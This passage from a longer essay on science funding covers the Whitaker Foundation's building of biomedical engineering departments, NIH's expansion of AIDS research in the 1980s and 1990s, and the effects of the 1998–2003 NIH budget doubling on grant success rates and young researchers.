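San Diego received the most. In 1988 its programme had six faculty members on half a floor of a medical school building. The foundation gave it $5 million in 1993 for new professors and shared facilities, and $18 million in 1997 for a building. Johns Hopkins received $17 million in 1998, which helped it construct a building and hire ten faculty members, according to the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*. According to Penn Today's *Whitaker Foundation Announces $14 Million Grants To Support Research, Education*, the University of Pennsylvania expected its award to pay for a building and to enlarge a department of 14 by more than half.

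The foundation required universities that received these awards to match its money, or come close, hoping they would keep paying after it closed. As Miller and colleagues explain, the largest awards also required the university to put the new department in its engineering school and develop a full undergraduate curriculum. The curriculum was probably important to the department's survival. A professor's salary continues long after a grant ends, and universities often divide their budgets by how many students each department teaches, so a department with undergraduates has income that does not depend on research grants.

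Don Giddens, the dean of engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought that the research grants had made people take the field seriously and that the departments would make it permanent. Starting with grants also suited the foundation's budget, since a single large building would have cost more than the foundation spent in a year in the 1980s.

### More money than planned

The foundation had trouble spending its endowment. It had about $200 million in 1991, and the rising stock market more than doubled that in four years. It increased its grants from $23.8 million in 1993 to $43.5 million in 1996, when it still had $421 million. In 1997 it earned about $72 million in interest, dividends and realised investment gains but spent only $50 million, according to figures in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Annual Reports* (2000). Its assets grew to $459 million that year,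 although it was trying to spend them down.

Katona said that the foundation could afford to fund "virtually every highly rated proposal" during the boom, and did not need a cut-off like the NIH's. This suggests that it had nearly reached the field's absorptive capacity for research grants, because further grants would have gone to lower-rated proposals. Paying for departments raised that capacity by creating professors who could apply for grants and supervise students, and it could use tens of millions of dollars at a time.

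The large awards had a capacity limit too, and the foundation may have reached it. Michael Neuman, who chaired the department at Michigan Technological University, admitted that the foundation "took a bit of a gamble" on his university, which was remote, had no medical school nearby and did little research in the life sciences. Robert Nerem, who directed a bioengineering institute at Georgia Tech, asked whether building 60, 70 or 80 departments had been the right strategy. A presentation from shortly before the closure, *BME education after Whitaker*, lists slower growth in the number of programmes as an expected effect, followed by "good?" in brackets.

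A department like Neuman's is a better guide to the marginal return on funding than San Diego's, which had risen to second in a national ranking by 2006. Such a department may still have been worth funding, because it could teach engineers well without doing much research. There is little sign that student quality fell as the field grew. Katona wrote that biomedical engineering students were reportedly among the best at almost every university.

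### How much the field grew

The number of biomedical engineering departments in the United States rose from 27 in 1991 to 74 in 2006, according to Science. The Philanthropy Roundtable gives 22 and 80. Degree programmes, some without their own department, increased from about 50 in 1990 to more than 100 in 2003. At San Diego, the numbers of faculty, graduate students and undergraduates tripled, to 18, 150 and 1,000.

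Some of this growth came from existing programmes becoming departments. Katona noted that departments now ran most programmes, whereas loosely connected groups of professors had often run them before. An engineer who moved from a mechanical engineering department to a new biomedical one raised the count but was not a new researcher. The move was more than relabelling, though, if the university then hired more people and built laboratories for them, as San Diego and Johns Hopkins did.

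Duke University credits the foundation with establishing more than 75 departments, about as many as existed in the whole country. The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits it with encouraging 30, which would mean that about 17 of the 47 departments that appeared after 1991 did so without its direct help. Katona said the grants also encouraged universities that received none to start departments, but those universities may equally have been responding to advances in biology and student demand. A simple comparison of funded and unfunded universities could not settle this. If Katona is right, the unfunded ones also benefited, so the comparison would understate the grants' effect. But the foundation chose universities it expected to succeed, which would make the grants look more effective than they were.

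Katona attributed the field's growth mainly to the rapid progress of biology and secondly to student interest, and he added that medical companies had begun to hire biomedical engineers. He thought the foundation had accelerated a change already under way. Shu Chien, a professor at San Diego, estimated that the field would have needed another twenty years to get as far without the foundation. Chien was not a neutral judge, since he had led the department that received the most money, but his estimate also implies that the field would have developed anyway.

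Federal money also grew. In 2000 Congress created the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering within the NIH, while doubling the NIH's total budget. By 2006 the institute had about $300 million a year, more than four times what the foundation spent at its peak. Miller and colleagues think the foundation's work probably helped bring about the institute. If so, this may have been the work's most valuable effect, but many other people also wanted more medical research at the time.

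The Philanthropy Roundtable reports that the foundation launched the careers of 1,500 biomedical engineers, who later started more than 100 companies and obtained 278 patents. These totals don't subtract what the grantees would have achieved in another department or with another funder's money.

### After the foundation closed

The foundation prepared the field for its closure by talking to other funders from the mid-1990s and telling universities and conferences of its plans in the second half of the decade. In 2003 it announced a last round of grants, worth $10 million. It still paid out nearly $64 million in 2004, much of it presumably as instalments on earlier awards. It also left $20 million for a fifteen-year programme to send young American bioengineers abroad for research.

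Nerem had feared that an oversupply of graduates would eventually hurt the smaller departments, but Miller and colleagues counted well over a hundred programmes in 2023, so there had been no general collapse. The departments most likely survived because of the universities' matching money and undergraduate demand for places. The count does not show how many of the professors still had enough money for research.

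New professors had the most to lose, as Katona acknowledged in 2006 when he said he would much rather have entered the field three or four years earlier. The new NIH institute gave their applications a 5 per cent bonus in its reviews. In 2005 the bonus helped seven more new professors qualify for the NIH's standard research grant, bringing the total to 24. Another 39 received exploratory grants, which required no preliminary results and averaged $350,000 over two years. Together, the exploratory grants were worth about $14 million, not far below the $18 million a year the foundation had been spending on young researchers.

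The institute was already making these grants before the foundation closed, however, so they only partly replaced the foundation's support. Nerem thought two years was too short, and he and Frank Yin, the president of the Biomedical Engineering Society, complained that most of the institute's money went to clinical imaging. The institute also had one of the lowest success rates for grant applications at the NIH, and its budget fell slightly in 2006. The Wallace H. Coulter Foundation offered awards to young bioengineers, but they were smaller than Whitaker's and lasted only two years. The number of biomedical engineers was still rising, and the foundation had created so many posts that research money was now scarcer than researchers.

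### Graduates and jobs

Some researchers worried that the foundation had trained more people than the field could employ. Katona admitted that he sometimes worried too, but he pointed to new funders, and his staff cited a government forecast that jobs in bioengineering would grow by 31 per cent by 2012, against 14 per cent for all jobs. But a high growth rate in a small occupation can mean few new jobs.

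Neuman was already seeing graduates leave the usual path. One had joined the car industry to study how crashes injure people. Another had become a child abuse counsellor and used her training to judge whether a fall could have caused a child's injuries. Katona liked this variety. Yin expected that graduates who wanted academic careers would spend longer as postdoctoral researchers as fewer faculty posts opened up.

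Biomedical engineering was also becoming more research-oriented, even though most graduates would work in industry, according to the presentation *BME education after Whitaker*. Students often did a research project in their final year instead of designing a product, although the body that accredits American engineering degrees required design. The presentation recommended putting design into every curriculum and keeping research optional. *Biomedical Engineering Professional Skills Development*, a later review, still describes preparing graduates for industry as a challenge. It also reports that students flocked to the subject after CNN Money called biomedical engineering the best job in America in 2012, six years after the foundation closed.

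More recent forecasts are much lower. *Implementation of a Biomedical Research Training Program for Early-Stage Undergraduate Students* cites expected growth of 5 per cent over ten years, with about 1,300 openings a year for bioengineers and biomedical engineers. There are well over a hundred programmes, so that is fewer than 13 openings a year for each. San Diego alone had 1,000 undergraduates in the subject in 2006, or about 250 in each year of a four-year degree. Most graduates must therefore go into other occupations or continue studying. Many may do well, since the degree can lead to medicine or other kinds of engineering. In 2023 Miller and colleagues still thought it necessary to explain why a company should hire a biomedical engineer instead of a chemical, electrical or mechanical one.

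## HIV research in the United States, 1981 to the late 1990s

HIV researchers had far less time than the Whitaker Foundation, which spent thirty years building up biomedical engineering. American doctors first described AIDS, which destroys the immune system, in mid-1981, before any scientist knew of the virus that causes it. The NIH spent $3.4 million on the disease in 1982 and $740.5 million in 1990, about 220 times as much.

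Scientists and activists complained at first that there was too little money, and later that NIH was spending the money badly. But NIH's grant review records show that good proposals were scarcest in the early years, when the budget was small, and became much more common after several years of large increases.

### NIH spending on AIDS

The figures up to 1991 come from *Supporting the NIH AIDS Research Program*, a chapter of a 1991 review by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health. The later figures come from Johnson's *AIDS Funding for Federal Government Programs* (1998).

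| Fiscal year | NIH spending on AIDS ($ million) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 3.4 | – |
| 1983 | 21.7 | 546% |
| 1984 | 44.1 | 104% |
| 1985 | 63.7 | 44% |
| 1986 | 134.7 | 111% |
| 1987 | 260.9 | 94% |
| 1988 | 473.3 | 81% |
| 1989 | 602.3 | 27% |
| 1990 | 740.5 | 23% |
| 1991 | 804.6 | 9% |
| 1992 | 1,047.5 | 30% |
| 1993 | 1,071.5 | 2% |
| 1994 | 1,296.5 | 21% |
| 1995 | 1,333.9 | 3% |
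| 1996 | 1,410.9 | 6% |
| 1997 | 1,501.1 | 6% |
| 1998 (estimate) | 1,607.1 | 7% |
| 1999 (request) | 1,730.8 | 8% |

The 1988 figure includes about $43 million for construction that NIH did not commit until 1989. The figure jumps in 1992 mostly because the government abolished a separate agency for addiction and mental health and moved much of its AIDS work to NIH. If we add that agency's spending to the 1991 figure and its successor's to the 1992 figure, the increase is only about 3 per cent.

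At first NIH had to take money for AIDS from other research. Congress first voted extra funds in July 1983, and they covered about $9 million of the $21.7 million NIH spent on AIDS that year. From 1986 Congress set aside money for AIDS in NIH's regular budget, and AIDS spending roughly doubled in each of the next three years. More than half of the AIDS money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which grew from the sixth largest of NIH's institutes in 1981 to the third largest in 1990.

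### What cancer research had already paid for

NIH could respond to AIDS partly because it had already spent heavily on the search for viruses that cause human cancer. In the 1960s many researchers came to believe that viruses caused human cancer, after Ludwik Gross found that they could cause leukaemia in mice. In 1964 Congress launched a programme to look for such viruses, according to *Evidences Suggesting Involvement of Viruses in Oral Squamous Cell Carcinoma*. The Cancer Research Institute's *When AIDS Was a Cancer* dates the programme, which became known as the Special Virus Cancer Program, to 1968.

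The historian Robin Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that the programme was bigger than the Human Genome Project, and compared it to a moonshot aimed at a planet whose existence was in dispute. The programme belonged to the National Cancer Institute, whose total budget rose from $181 million to $378 million in three years in the early 1970s, according to The Cancer Letter. The institute relied on contracts, under which its officials decided what work they wanted and paid a laboratory to do it. Under an ordinary NIH grant, a scientist proposes the work and other scientists judge it.

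In March 1974 a committee led by the molecular biologist Norton Zinder recommended that the programme switch most of its research to grants, spread the work among more scientists and change the groups that reviewed it. The recommendations implied that the contracts kept the money among too few scientists. The programme also failed in its main aim of finding a virus that caused human cancer, although it produced a lot of basic knowledge about how viruses and tumours work.

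It also moved scientists into the study of retroviruses, which copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir by researchers whom the programme funded, describes one such move. The researchers had surveyed cancer patients for signs of a different kind of virus and found nothing, so they needed a new subject quickly. Robert Huebner, one of the programme's founders, supported their work even when it seemed outside his own interests. Robert Gallo, who stayed close to the programme's staff, told an NIH interviewer that by the 1970s he was devoting a third to a half of his laboratory's work to the search for a human retrovirus. He said that if he had devoted all of it to the search, he would never have had any publications.

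HIV is a retrovirus. A group at the Pasteur Institute in Paris isolated it in 1983, and Gallo's laboratory helped show in 1984 that it caused AIDS. The Institute of Medicine's committee wrote that the cancer programme's people and facilities had switched quickly to HIV, and that the progress already made would have been impossible without such earlier research. Methods for screening cancer drugs also led to AZT, the first approved treatment for HIV.

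The spending on cancer viruses was therefore much more valuable than it looked in 1974. This was partly luck, because nobody could have predicted that a retrovirus would cause the next great epidemic. The outcome also doesn't refute Zinder's criticism of how the institute awarded its contracts. If the institute had spread the same money among more laboratories, the United States might have had even more retrovirus specialists in 1981.

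### How NIH recruited researchers

NIH normally waited for scientists to send in proposals, which was too slow for AIDS. Its own laboratories could change direction at once, and they received 47 per cent of the AIDS budget in 1982, compared with about 12 per cent of the rest of NIH's budget. The quickest way to fund research outside NIH was to add money to existing grants on sexually transmitted diseases and on Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer common in AIDS patients.

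Targeted calls for proposals took longer. The National Cancer Institute began drafting one after holding a conference on AIDS-related diseases in September 1981, but did not issue it until August 1982 and made the first awards in March 1983.

As the AIDS budget grew, NIH turned to contracts, which made up 53 per cent of its AIDS funding in 1986 but only 5 per cent of its other funding. It also used cooperative agreements, a type of grant under which NIH staff help to direct the work. These agreements were typically worth between $500,000 and $1 million and paid for networks of hospitals that tested drugs and for groups that tried to discover drugs or develop vaccines.

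NIH defined AIDS research narrowly so that established scientists would have to change what they worked on to qualify. This made it harder to relabel existing work as AIDS research. By 1990 the Institute of Medicine's committee thought the policy had achieved its purpose, and it recommended that NIH also count closely related work in immunology and virology.

Training received about 1 per cent of NIH's AIDS budget in 1990, compared with nearly 4 per cent of the rest of its budget, and the committee recommended tripling the AIDS share. NIH had filled the field mainly by attracting researchers who already had laboratories. That was sensible in an emergency, because a graduate student who started in 1983 would not have been running a laboratory until the 1990s.

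The early AIDS proposals were often weak. NIH's reviewers scored each one from 100 (best) to 500 (worst). In 1983 the National Cancer Institute's cut-off for other grants was 181, but 17 of its 30 AIDS grants scored worse than 200. In 1985 only one of 18 did. The committee concluded that in the early years "high-quality proposals were scarce".

The number of research project grants for AIDS rose from 182 in 1986 to 501 in 1988. Between 1987 and 1988, the number of proposals NIAID received in response to its calls fell from 250 to 130, while the number scientists submitted on their own initiative rose from 150 to more than 400. In 1989 NIH reviewed 886 AIDS proposals and funded 273, or 31 per cent, compared with 28 per cent of other proposals. The median score of the funded AIDS grants was 161, only slightly worse than the 153 for other grants.

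So after about seven years AIDS proposals seemed nearly as good as the rest. However, from 1988 NIH set up separate groups to review AIDS proposals within six months, and specialists in a new field may have scored their colleagues' proposals more generously than a general panel would have. The totals also do not show how many applicants were new to the field, since an established AIDS researcher could submit several proposals.

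### Too few people to manage the grants

NIAID set up a Division of AIDS in January 1986 to run its programmes outside NIH. The money for them grew much faster than anyone could reasonably manage:

| Year | Money managed ($ million) | Staff | $ million per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 52.3 | 4 | 13.1 |
| 1987 | 129.6 | 13 | 10.0 |
| 1988 | 203.2 | 42 | 4.8 |

The staff commonly worked 80 hours a week, and a third of them left each year. The overload delayed projects. NIH had also chosen to use contracts and cooperative agreements, which officials must plan and monitor much more closely than ordinary grants.

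The White House budget office limited how many people NIH could employ, regardless of its funding, and was slow to raise the limit as the AIDS budget grew. In 1986, only 9 of the 235 staff positions for AIDS were new, and NIH had taken the rest from other work. Even when it had permission to hire, NIH took an average of eight and a half months to process a senior appointment, and it paid its senior physicians about half what medical schools paid. The budget office relaxed the limits in 1990, and NIH then planned to increase its AIDS staff from 763 to 1,072 in one year.

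NIH's hospital had similar trouble and could at first staff only 14 of the 26 beds in a new unit assigned to AIDS research. Higher pay did help here. After a 1986 law let NIH offer nurses more competitive salaries, the number of nurses rose by 25 per cent, and the proportion leaving each year fell from 25 to 13 per cent by 1989.

NIH cut the usual review period from ten or eleven months to six, according to *AIDS Research*, a study by GAO, Congress's auditors.

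### When the complaint changed

In 1986 a joint committee of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine called for a massive increase in AIDS spending. It also criticised NIH for not enlisting enough university researchers, according to The Scientist's *AIDS Funding Outlook Hazy*. The Scientist's *Slow Response to AIDS Report Disappoints Panel* reports that some committee members later complained that the government had done very little about their recommendations.

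In the spring of 1987, the AIDS researcher Paul Naylor wanted the federal research budget tripled, but when Pendlebury spoke to him in 1988, he thought spending was approaching the most that could be effective (*AIDS In The USA*).

The Institute of Medicine's 1991 review committee recommended an immediate funding increase of up to 25 per cent, or about $185 million. It thought that most areas of research could use the money productively at once, but that a few underdeveloped areas, which may have included behavioural research and nursing, would need several years to build up. According to National Academy Press, the review's organisers had tried to find a chairman and a majority of members who neither did AIDS research for NIH nor sat on its main AIDS advisory groups.

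The committee's best evidence came from proposal reviews. Reviewers were rating about 37 per cent of AIDS proposals excellent or outstanding, but NIH expected to fund only 25 per cent of the nearly 1,000 it would approve in 1991. That would leave roughly a hundred good projects unfunded. By this measure, NIH, which had funded many weak proposals eight years earlier, now had more good ones than it could afford.

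*AIDS Research at the NIH* (1992), by the activist organisation Treatment Action Group, reviewed the whole $800 million programme, including 2,625 grants and contracts outside NIH. The group condemned the administration for refusing to raise the budget, but it was also one of the first critics to examine, grant by grant, what the existing money was paying for.

Confidence fell in 1993 and 1994. William Paul, the director of the NIH Office of AIDS Research, later told Congress that an international conference in Berlin had dismayed scientists and patients. Few new drugs or vaccines seemed to be on the way. Paul's office gathered a small group of eminent scientists to ask what was missing. By then they were more worried about a lack of ideas than a lack of money, and the virologist Bernard Fields argued that NIH needed to return to basic research.

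The complaint therefore changed between about 1992 and 1996, and 1994 is probably the best single date. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a few public statements by people with different interests. The date also applies only to what people said. Judging by review scores, good proposals were scarcest between 1983 and 1987, when most critics were demanding more money. AIDS research badly needed a bigger budget, but NIH could not yet find enough good people to spend it on.

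### The Levine panel

The Nobel laureate Phillip Sharp, one of the scientists Paul's office consulted, proposed an evaluation of the whole AIDS programme. In February 1995, NIH appointed a working group under Arnold Levine, a molecular biologist at Princeton. It had 118 members, including Nobel laureates, drug company executives and representatives of people with HIV. According to BioWorld, the industry representative was Roy Vagelos, former chairman of the drug company Merck. Goodman writes in *An 'Iterative Process'* that some members doubted that they could get the information they needed from 24 institutes and centres in time, or that anybody would act on it.

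Six panels studied clinical trials, drug discovery, vaccines, the biology of the disease, behavioural research and epidemiology. In March 1996 the group made 14 recommendations (NIH, 1996). The main ones were to double the share of the budget for research that scientists proposed themselves, strengthen vaccine research and merge the networks that ran trials in adults. The group also thought the field needed many more new investigators. Levine said the group had asked for different priorities, not a larger budget (The NIH Record, 1996).

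The most detailed criticism of quality came from the clinical trials panel. Spencer Cox, an AIDS activist who sat on the panel, described its findings in *OAR Advisory Panel Would Meld 12 Trials Networks into One*. NIH was spending about $250 million a year on trials. The panel judged that about half of this paid for good research on treating AIDS, a quarter went to badly designed or poorly justified studies, and another quarter went to work that had little to do with AIDS, whatever its quality. The spending on unrelated work suggests that some of it had been relabelled as AIDS research despite the narrow definition of the 1980s, though the institutes' accounting may have been partly to blame. Costs were so hard to compare that a $3 million programme at one institute might be equivalent to a $14 million programme at another.

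Cox's examples suggest that poor coordination did more damage than a shortage of scientists. At least seven institutes had failed to work together and had built twelve overlapping trial networks. The National Eye Institute's network studied an infection that blinded AIDS patients but did not measure the same infection in the rest of the body. NIAID was paying for a fifteenth study of oral interferon after fourteen had given no reason to think it worked. Five years earlier, the Institute of Medicine had recommended stronger central planning instead of a separate AIDS institute, according to National Academy Press.

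NIH acted on some of the panel's advice. Between 1994 and its budget request for 1998, the Office of AIDS Research increased the number of research grants by 50 per cent, while the AIDS budget rose by about 19 per cent. But the office had begun this shift before the panel reported, so the panel deserves only part of the credit. In December 1996, NIH also recruited the Nobel laureate David Baltimore to lead the vaccine effort. MIT News (1996) reported that scientists and activists welcomed the appointment.

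Other changes met resistance. Benowitz's *Observers Praise AIDS Report But Foresee Problems In Implementation* reports that many people who liked the recommendations doubted that NIH would carry them out, and Treatment Action Group's *Annus Mirabilis* describes opposition from officials. Congress had given the Office of AIDS Research control of the AIDS budget in 1993, but in 1996 it sent the money directly to the institutes. A year later, Congress compromised and let the office distribute the funds. Because the office could not count on controlling the money, it had little power to make institutes merge their networks.

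### Drugs by 1996 but no vaccine

The outlook for patients improved dramatically in 1995 and 1996. Protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that HIV needs to reproduce, greatly reduced the amount of virus in the blood when doctors combined them with older drugs. The journal *Science* named the new treatments its breakthrough of 1996. Drug companies developed the protease inhibitors, but their work built on years of publicly funded research into the virus.

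One of NIH's own trial networks had already produced a major result in 1994, when it found that giving AZT to pregnant women with HIV, and then to their babies, reduced transmission by as much as two thirds. Around 7,000 women with HIV gave birth in the United States each year, and without treatment about a quarter of them passed the virus to their children. If the full reduction held in ordinary care, AZT could prevent more than 1,000 infections a year. A result this valuable could make up for many poor studies, so the trials may have been a good investment overall even though the panel found that only half the trials money went to good research. The panel's finding also can't be used to estimate what the last few million dollars added.

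These successes also show that early judgments can be unreliable. In 1993, when the budget had already passed $1 billion a year, eminent scientists thought progress had stalled. Within three years, doctors had a far more effective treatment.

Vaccine research had no such success. Gonsalves (2000) recalled in *NIH-Funded AIDS Vaccine Research* that at the start of the epidemic many people expected a vaccine to be easier to develop than a treatment. NIAID supported 52 trials of 27 vaccines between 1987 and 1999, with more than 3,200 volunteers, but all were early trials of safety and immune response. In 1997 President Clinton set a goal of developing a vaccine within ten years, but none had been developed by 2007.

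Money was probably not the main obstacle to a vaccine. Researchers did not know what kind of immune response would protect people, and none of the leading vaccines produced a strong and lasting response. But Gonsalves thought that NIH could use more money for vaccines, and he criticised how it divided what it had. In 1998 NIH spent $148 million on 647 grants and contracts, an average of about $229,000 each. Most experiments on macaques, the monkeys used to test vaccines, had been small pilot studies whose different methods made their results hard to compare. Gonsalves wanted studies with more than three or four animals in each group.

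Macaques were expensive and scarce, so researchers with larger grants could not immediately run larger experiments. Gonsalves recommended new breeding programmes to increase the supply of macaques, much as fellowships increase the supply of researchers. He also wanted to train more people to study human immunology, because most of NIH's work on immunity used mice.

NIAID tried to attract newcomers with small, quick grants for unusual ideas. *New Grant Program Encourages Innovative AIDS Vaccine Research* (NIAID, 1997) gave an application deadline of 23 May for a call due out on 7 March, and the institute announced the first 49 awards in September. It had made 97 awards by May 1999, according to *Status of AIDS Vaccine Research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)* (NIAID, 1999).

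The AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition's *8 Years and Counting* (1999) complained that applications were falling and that a growing share of awards went to researchers NIAID had always supported. The coalition gave no numbers, and it was campaigning for faster progress. Still, we would expect applications to fall if the first call attracted most of the outsiders who already had an idea and a laboratory. To keep recruiting after that, NIAID would have had to advertise more widely, as the coalition recommended, or train new vaccine researchers.

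### Did AIDS research take scientists from other diseases?

Many scientists feared that the growth of AIDS research would harm other fields. The usual reply was that those fields had not lost money to AIDS. Interviews at NIH and in Congress suggested that politicians treated the AIDS budget as separate from 1985 to 1989, so other diseases would probably not have received the funds without AIDS. NIH's non-AIDS budget also nearly doubled between 1981 and 1990, a rise of about 16 per cent after adjusting for the growing cost of research.

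AIDS research drew people away from other work more than it drew money. NIH had set out to persuade established scientists to switch to AIDS research, and those who did had less time for other subjects. The effect is clearest among NIH's own staff. Between 1981 and 1989 the number working on AIDS rose from none to 780, while the number working on everything else fell by 165, even though the budget for that work had grown. In 1989 the National Cancer Institute was still filling half of its 188 AIDS positions at the expense of its other research.

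Some of the lost work may have been less valuable than what replaced it, and AIDS research also helped other fields. Scientists who studied how HIV enters cells learned a great deal about CD4, a molecule on the surface of immune cells. Most of the scientists and doctors surveyed by congressional staff in 1990 thought that AIDS research had contributed substantially to virology, immunology and molecular biology. The survey could not measure what AIDS researchers would have discovered about cancer or heart disease if they had studied those instead.

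The argument continued after budget growth slowed. In 1997 Congress held hearings on how NIH chose its priorities, and Johnson reports that critics accused it of following politics and media attention to diseases such as AIDS and breast cancer. NIH replied that it followed scientific opportunity. In AIDS research, NIH had created many of those opportunities itself by paying for the laboratories, trial networks and specialists that made further research possible.

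## The doubling of the NIH budget and the 2009 stimulus grants

By 1998 biomedical research was an established field in the United States, and its scientists sent NIH more than 20,000 applications a year for the standard research grant alone. NIH is a useful case because it keeps records of the applications it rejects as well as those it funds. Economists have used these records to measure what marginal grants produced, which nobody has done for the Rockefeller or Whitaker programmes. NIH's funding also rose suddenly twice, first between 1998 and 2003 and then with the economic stimulus of 2009.

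### Five years of growth, then a freeze

In 1998 members of both parties in Congress wanted to double NIH's budget over ten years. The Clinton administration decided to do it in five, and the Bush administration completed the increase in 2003. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) reports that the annual budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion. After adjusting for the rising cost of research, the increase was 66 per cent.

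The budget then grew by 3 per cent in 2004, 2.2 per cent in 2005 and almost nothing in 2006 and 2007. Because costs kept rising, it could buy 10.9 per cent less research in 2007 than in 2004. By Freeman and Van Reenen's figures, NIH had lost only about a quarter of what it had gained, since a budget that grows by 66 per cent and then loses 10.9 per cent is still about 48 per cent larger than at the start. Yet they wrote in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that the decline had largely undone the increase. Even though the budget was larger, scientists found it much harder to get a grant in 2006 than in 1998.

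### More applicants for fewer grants

In American biomedical research, a senior scientist wins a grant and runs a laboratory, where graduate students and postdoctoral researchers (postdocs) do most of the practical work. When NIH's budget grew, laboratories hired more of them. Many of the new postdocs came from abroad, and about half of the foreign-born ones had earned their doctorates outside the United States. The supply of junior researchers was quite elastic because American laboratories could recruit people trained in other countries.

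NIH used the money to make more grants and larger ones. Between 1997 and 2003 the number of new awards under its standard grant, the R01, rose by 30 per cent, and their average value rose by 59 per cent, from about $217,000 to $345,000. Research costs rose by roughly a fifth over the same period, so the average new grant was about a third larger in real terms. Some of that increase probably went into higher pay for existing staff.

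During these years the number of applications rose roughly in line with the number of awards. NIH funded about a quarter of new proposals throughout, a share it considered right for their quality, so it did not have to accept a larger proportion of them to spend the money. The trouble began when the budget stopped growing, as Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for R01s and similar grants show:

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
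|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people without a previous grant | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previous grant holders | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

NIH made fewer of these awards in 2006 than in 1998, although its budget was about 50 per cent larger in real terms. One reason is that each grant cost more. Another is that NIH grants last about four years on average, so in 2006 the agency was still paying for many projects it had approved during the boom. Applications had also risen by 43 per cent since 1998.

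Applications increased after 2003 even though the number of grants fell. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a simple model in which each scientist needs one grant and can submit zero, one or two proposals. The best scientists submit one because they are almost certain to succeed. When grants become scarcer, some very good scientists also start to doubt their chances and submit a second proposal to protect their laboratories. Between 2003 and 2006, the success rate of new proposals at the first attempt fell from 17 to 8 per cent. By 2007, successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award.

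Writing these extra proposals took time away from research, and other scientists had to review them. Freeman and Van Reenen also suspect, though they have no direct measure of it, that the competition made scientists more cautious, since a manageable project on a fashionable subject is easier to defend to reviewers.

The National Science Foundation had a similar experience when it tried to reduce the time scientists spent on applications. Between 1997 and 2006 it raised its average award by 72 per cent but the number of awards by only 13 per cent, expecting scientists with larger grants to write fewer proposals. Instead, the number of proposals rose from about 20,000 to 31,500, and the success rate fell from 30 to 21 per cent.

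### Who lost most

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that young researchers bore most of the harm. An unusually large number had started training during the boom and were competing for permanent posts after it ended. About three quarters of postdocs obtained academic jobs in the 1970s, but in the 2000s no more than 20 to 30 per cent could expect an academic research post.

The grant figures support this argument only in part. Between 1998 and 2006, awards to people without a previous grant fell by 10 per cent and awards to previous holders by 2 per cent. But the success rates of both groups fell by roughly a third. Established scientists who lost a grant might have to dismiss staff or close a laboratory. NIH's own laboratories had more than 1,000 senior investigators and cut that number by 9 per cent.

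Postdocs rarely applied for R01s, so these figures leave out anyone who never got as far as applying. But postdocs' difficulties had begun well before 1998. The number of postdocs per 100 tenured professors in the life sciences rose from 54 in 1987 to 77 by 1999. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in the biological sciences rose by 18 per cent, modestly more than the 13 per cent rise in senior life science faculty.

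Scientists were also becoming independent later. The average recipient of a first R01 was 35.2 years old in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen criticize NIH for not using its billions of extra dollars to improve the careers of graduate students and postdocs, though they don't blame the doubling for the rise in age.

The shortage of grants lasted well beyond 2007. *Shifting Demographics among Research Project Grant Awardees* (2016) reports that the number of applicants had risen steadily since the early 2000s while the number of awards stayed flat.

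### The case for growing gradually

Economists have long used a model called the accelerator to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. Freeman and Van Reenen apply it to scientists. Let K be the number of researchers in a field, I the number who enter each year and δ the share who leave. Then:

K this year = I + (1 − δ) × K last year

When a field's size is constant, it needs only enough recruits to replace the people who leave. While it is growing, it needs additional recruits, but only until it reaches its new size. The number of openings then drops sharply, even if nobody cuts the budget.

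Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 5 per cent leave each year, and its funder wants 1,500. At the new size, the field will need 75 recruits a year to replace those who leave. The table shows what happens if it grows by the same number of people each year until it reaches 1,500.

| Years taken to grow | Recruits in last year of growth | Recruits each year afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
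| 5 | 170 | 75 | 56% |
| 10 | 123 | 75 | 39% |
| 20 | 99 | 75 | 24% |

If training a researcher takes several years, the people who began in the best years will finish after the openings have disappeared.

Fast growth can also waste money while it is happening. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption rises more than proportionally with the speed of growth, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. In many such models, the cost of adjustment depends on the square of the change. Adding 100 researchers a year for five years then costs 5 × 100², or 50,000 units, while adding 50 a year for ten years costs half as much, 10 × 50², or 25,000. Economists have found these costs substantial for research compared with other kinds of investment, though Freeman and Van Reenen don't estimate them for NIH.

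The disadvantage of gradual growth is delay. In the example above, the field that takes twenty years to reach 1,500 researchers has 3,750 fewer researcher-years over those twenty years than the one that takes five. The right speed depends on how much those researcher-years are worth. In the 1980s, when AIDS was spreading and had no treatment, it was reasonable to tolerate a lot of waste to get results sooner. Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better, but biomedical research as a whole faced no comparable emergency in 1998.

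They propose that Congress choose the share of national income it wants to spend on research and move towards it smoothly. Because Congress sets budgets every year and cannot easily commit to future ones, they also suggest adding a small sum to each grant for universities to save and use to support researchers when funding is short. They admit it is hard to know how well this would work.

They would also favour younger scientists when two proposals are equally good. Researchers learn from a project as well as producing results, and a scientist of 35 has more years to use that knowledge than one of 60. Earlier grants might also make science a more attractive career, since students would not have to wait until their forties to run a laboratory.

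### What the doubling produced

Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling accelerated research. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, but no faster than before. Between 1995 and 2005, biology and medicine received a rising share of the basic research budget, but their share of American scientific articles did not rise.

This is weak evidence of failure. A project that NIH approved in 2002 might not have produced its main results until after 2005, and a count of papers doesn't measure any improvement in their quality. Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the extra money. Still, a large increase in output should have been visible by 2005, at least from the first grants.

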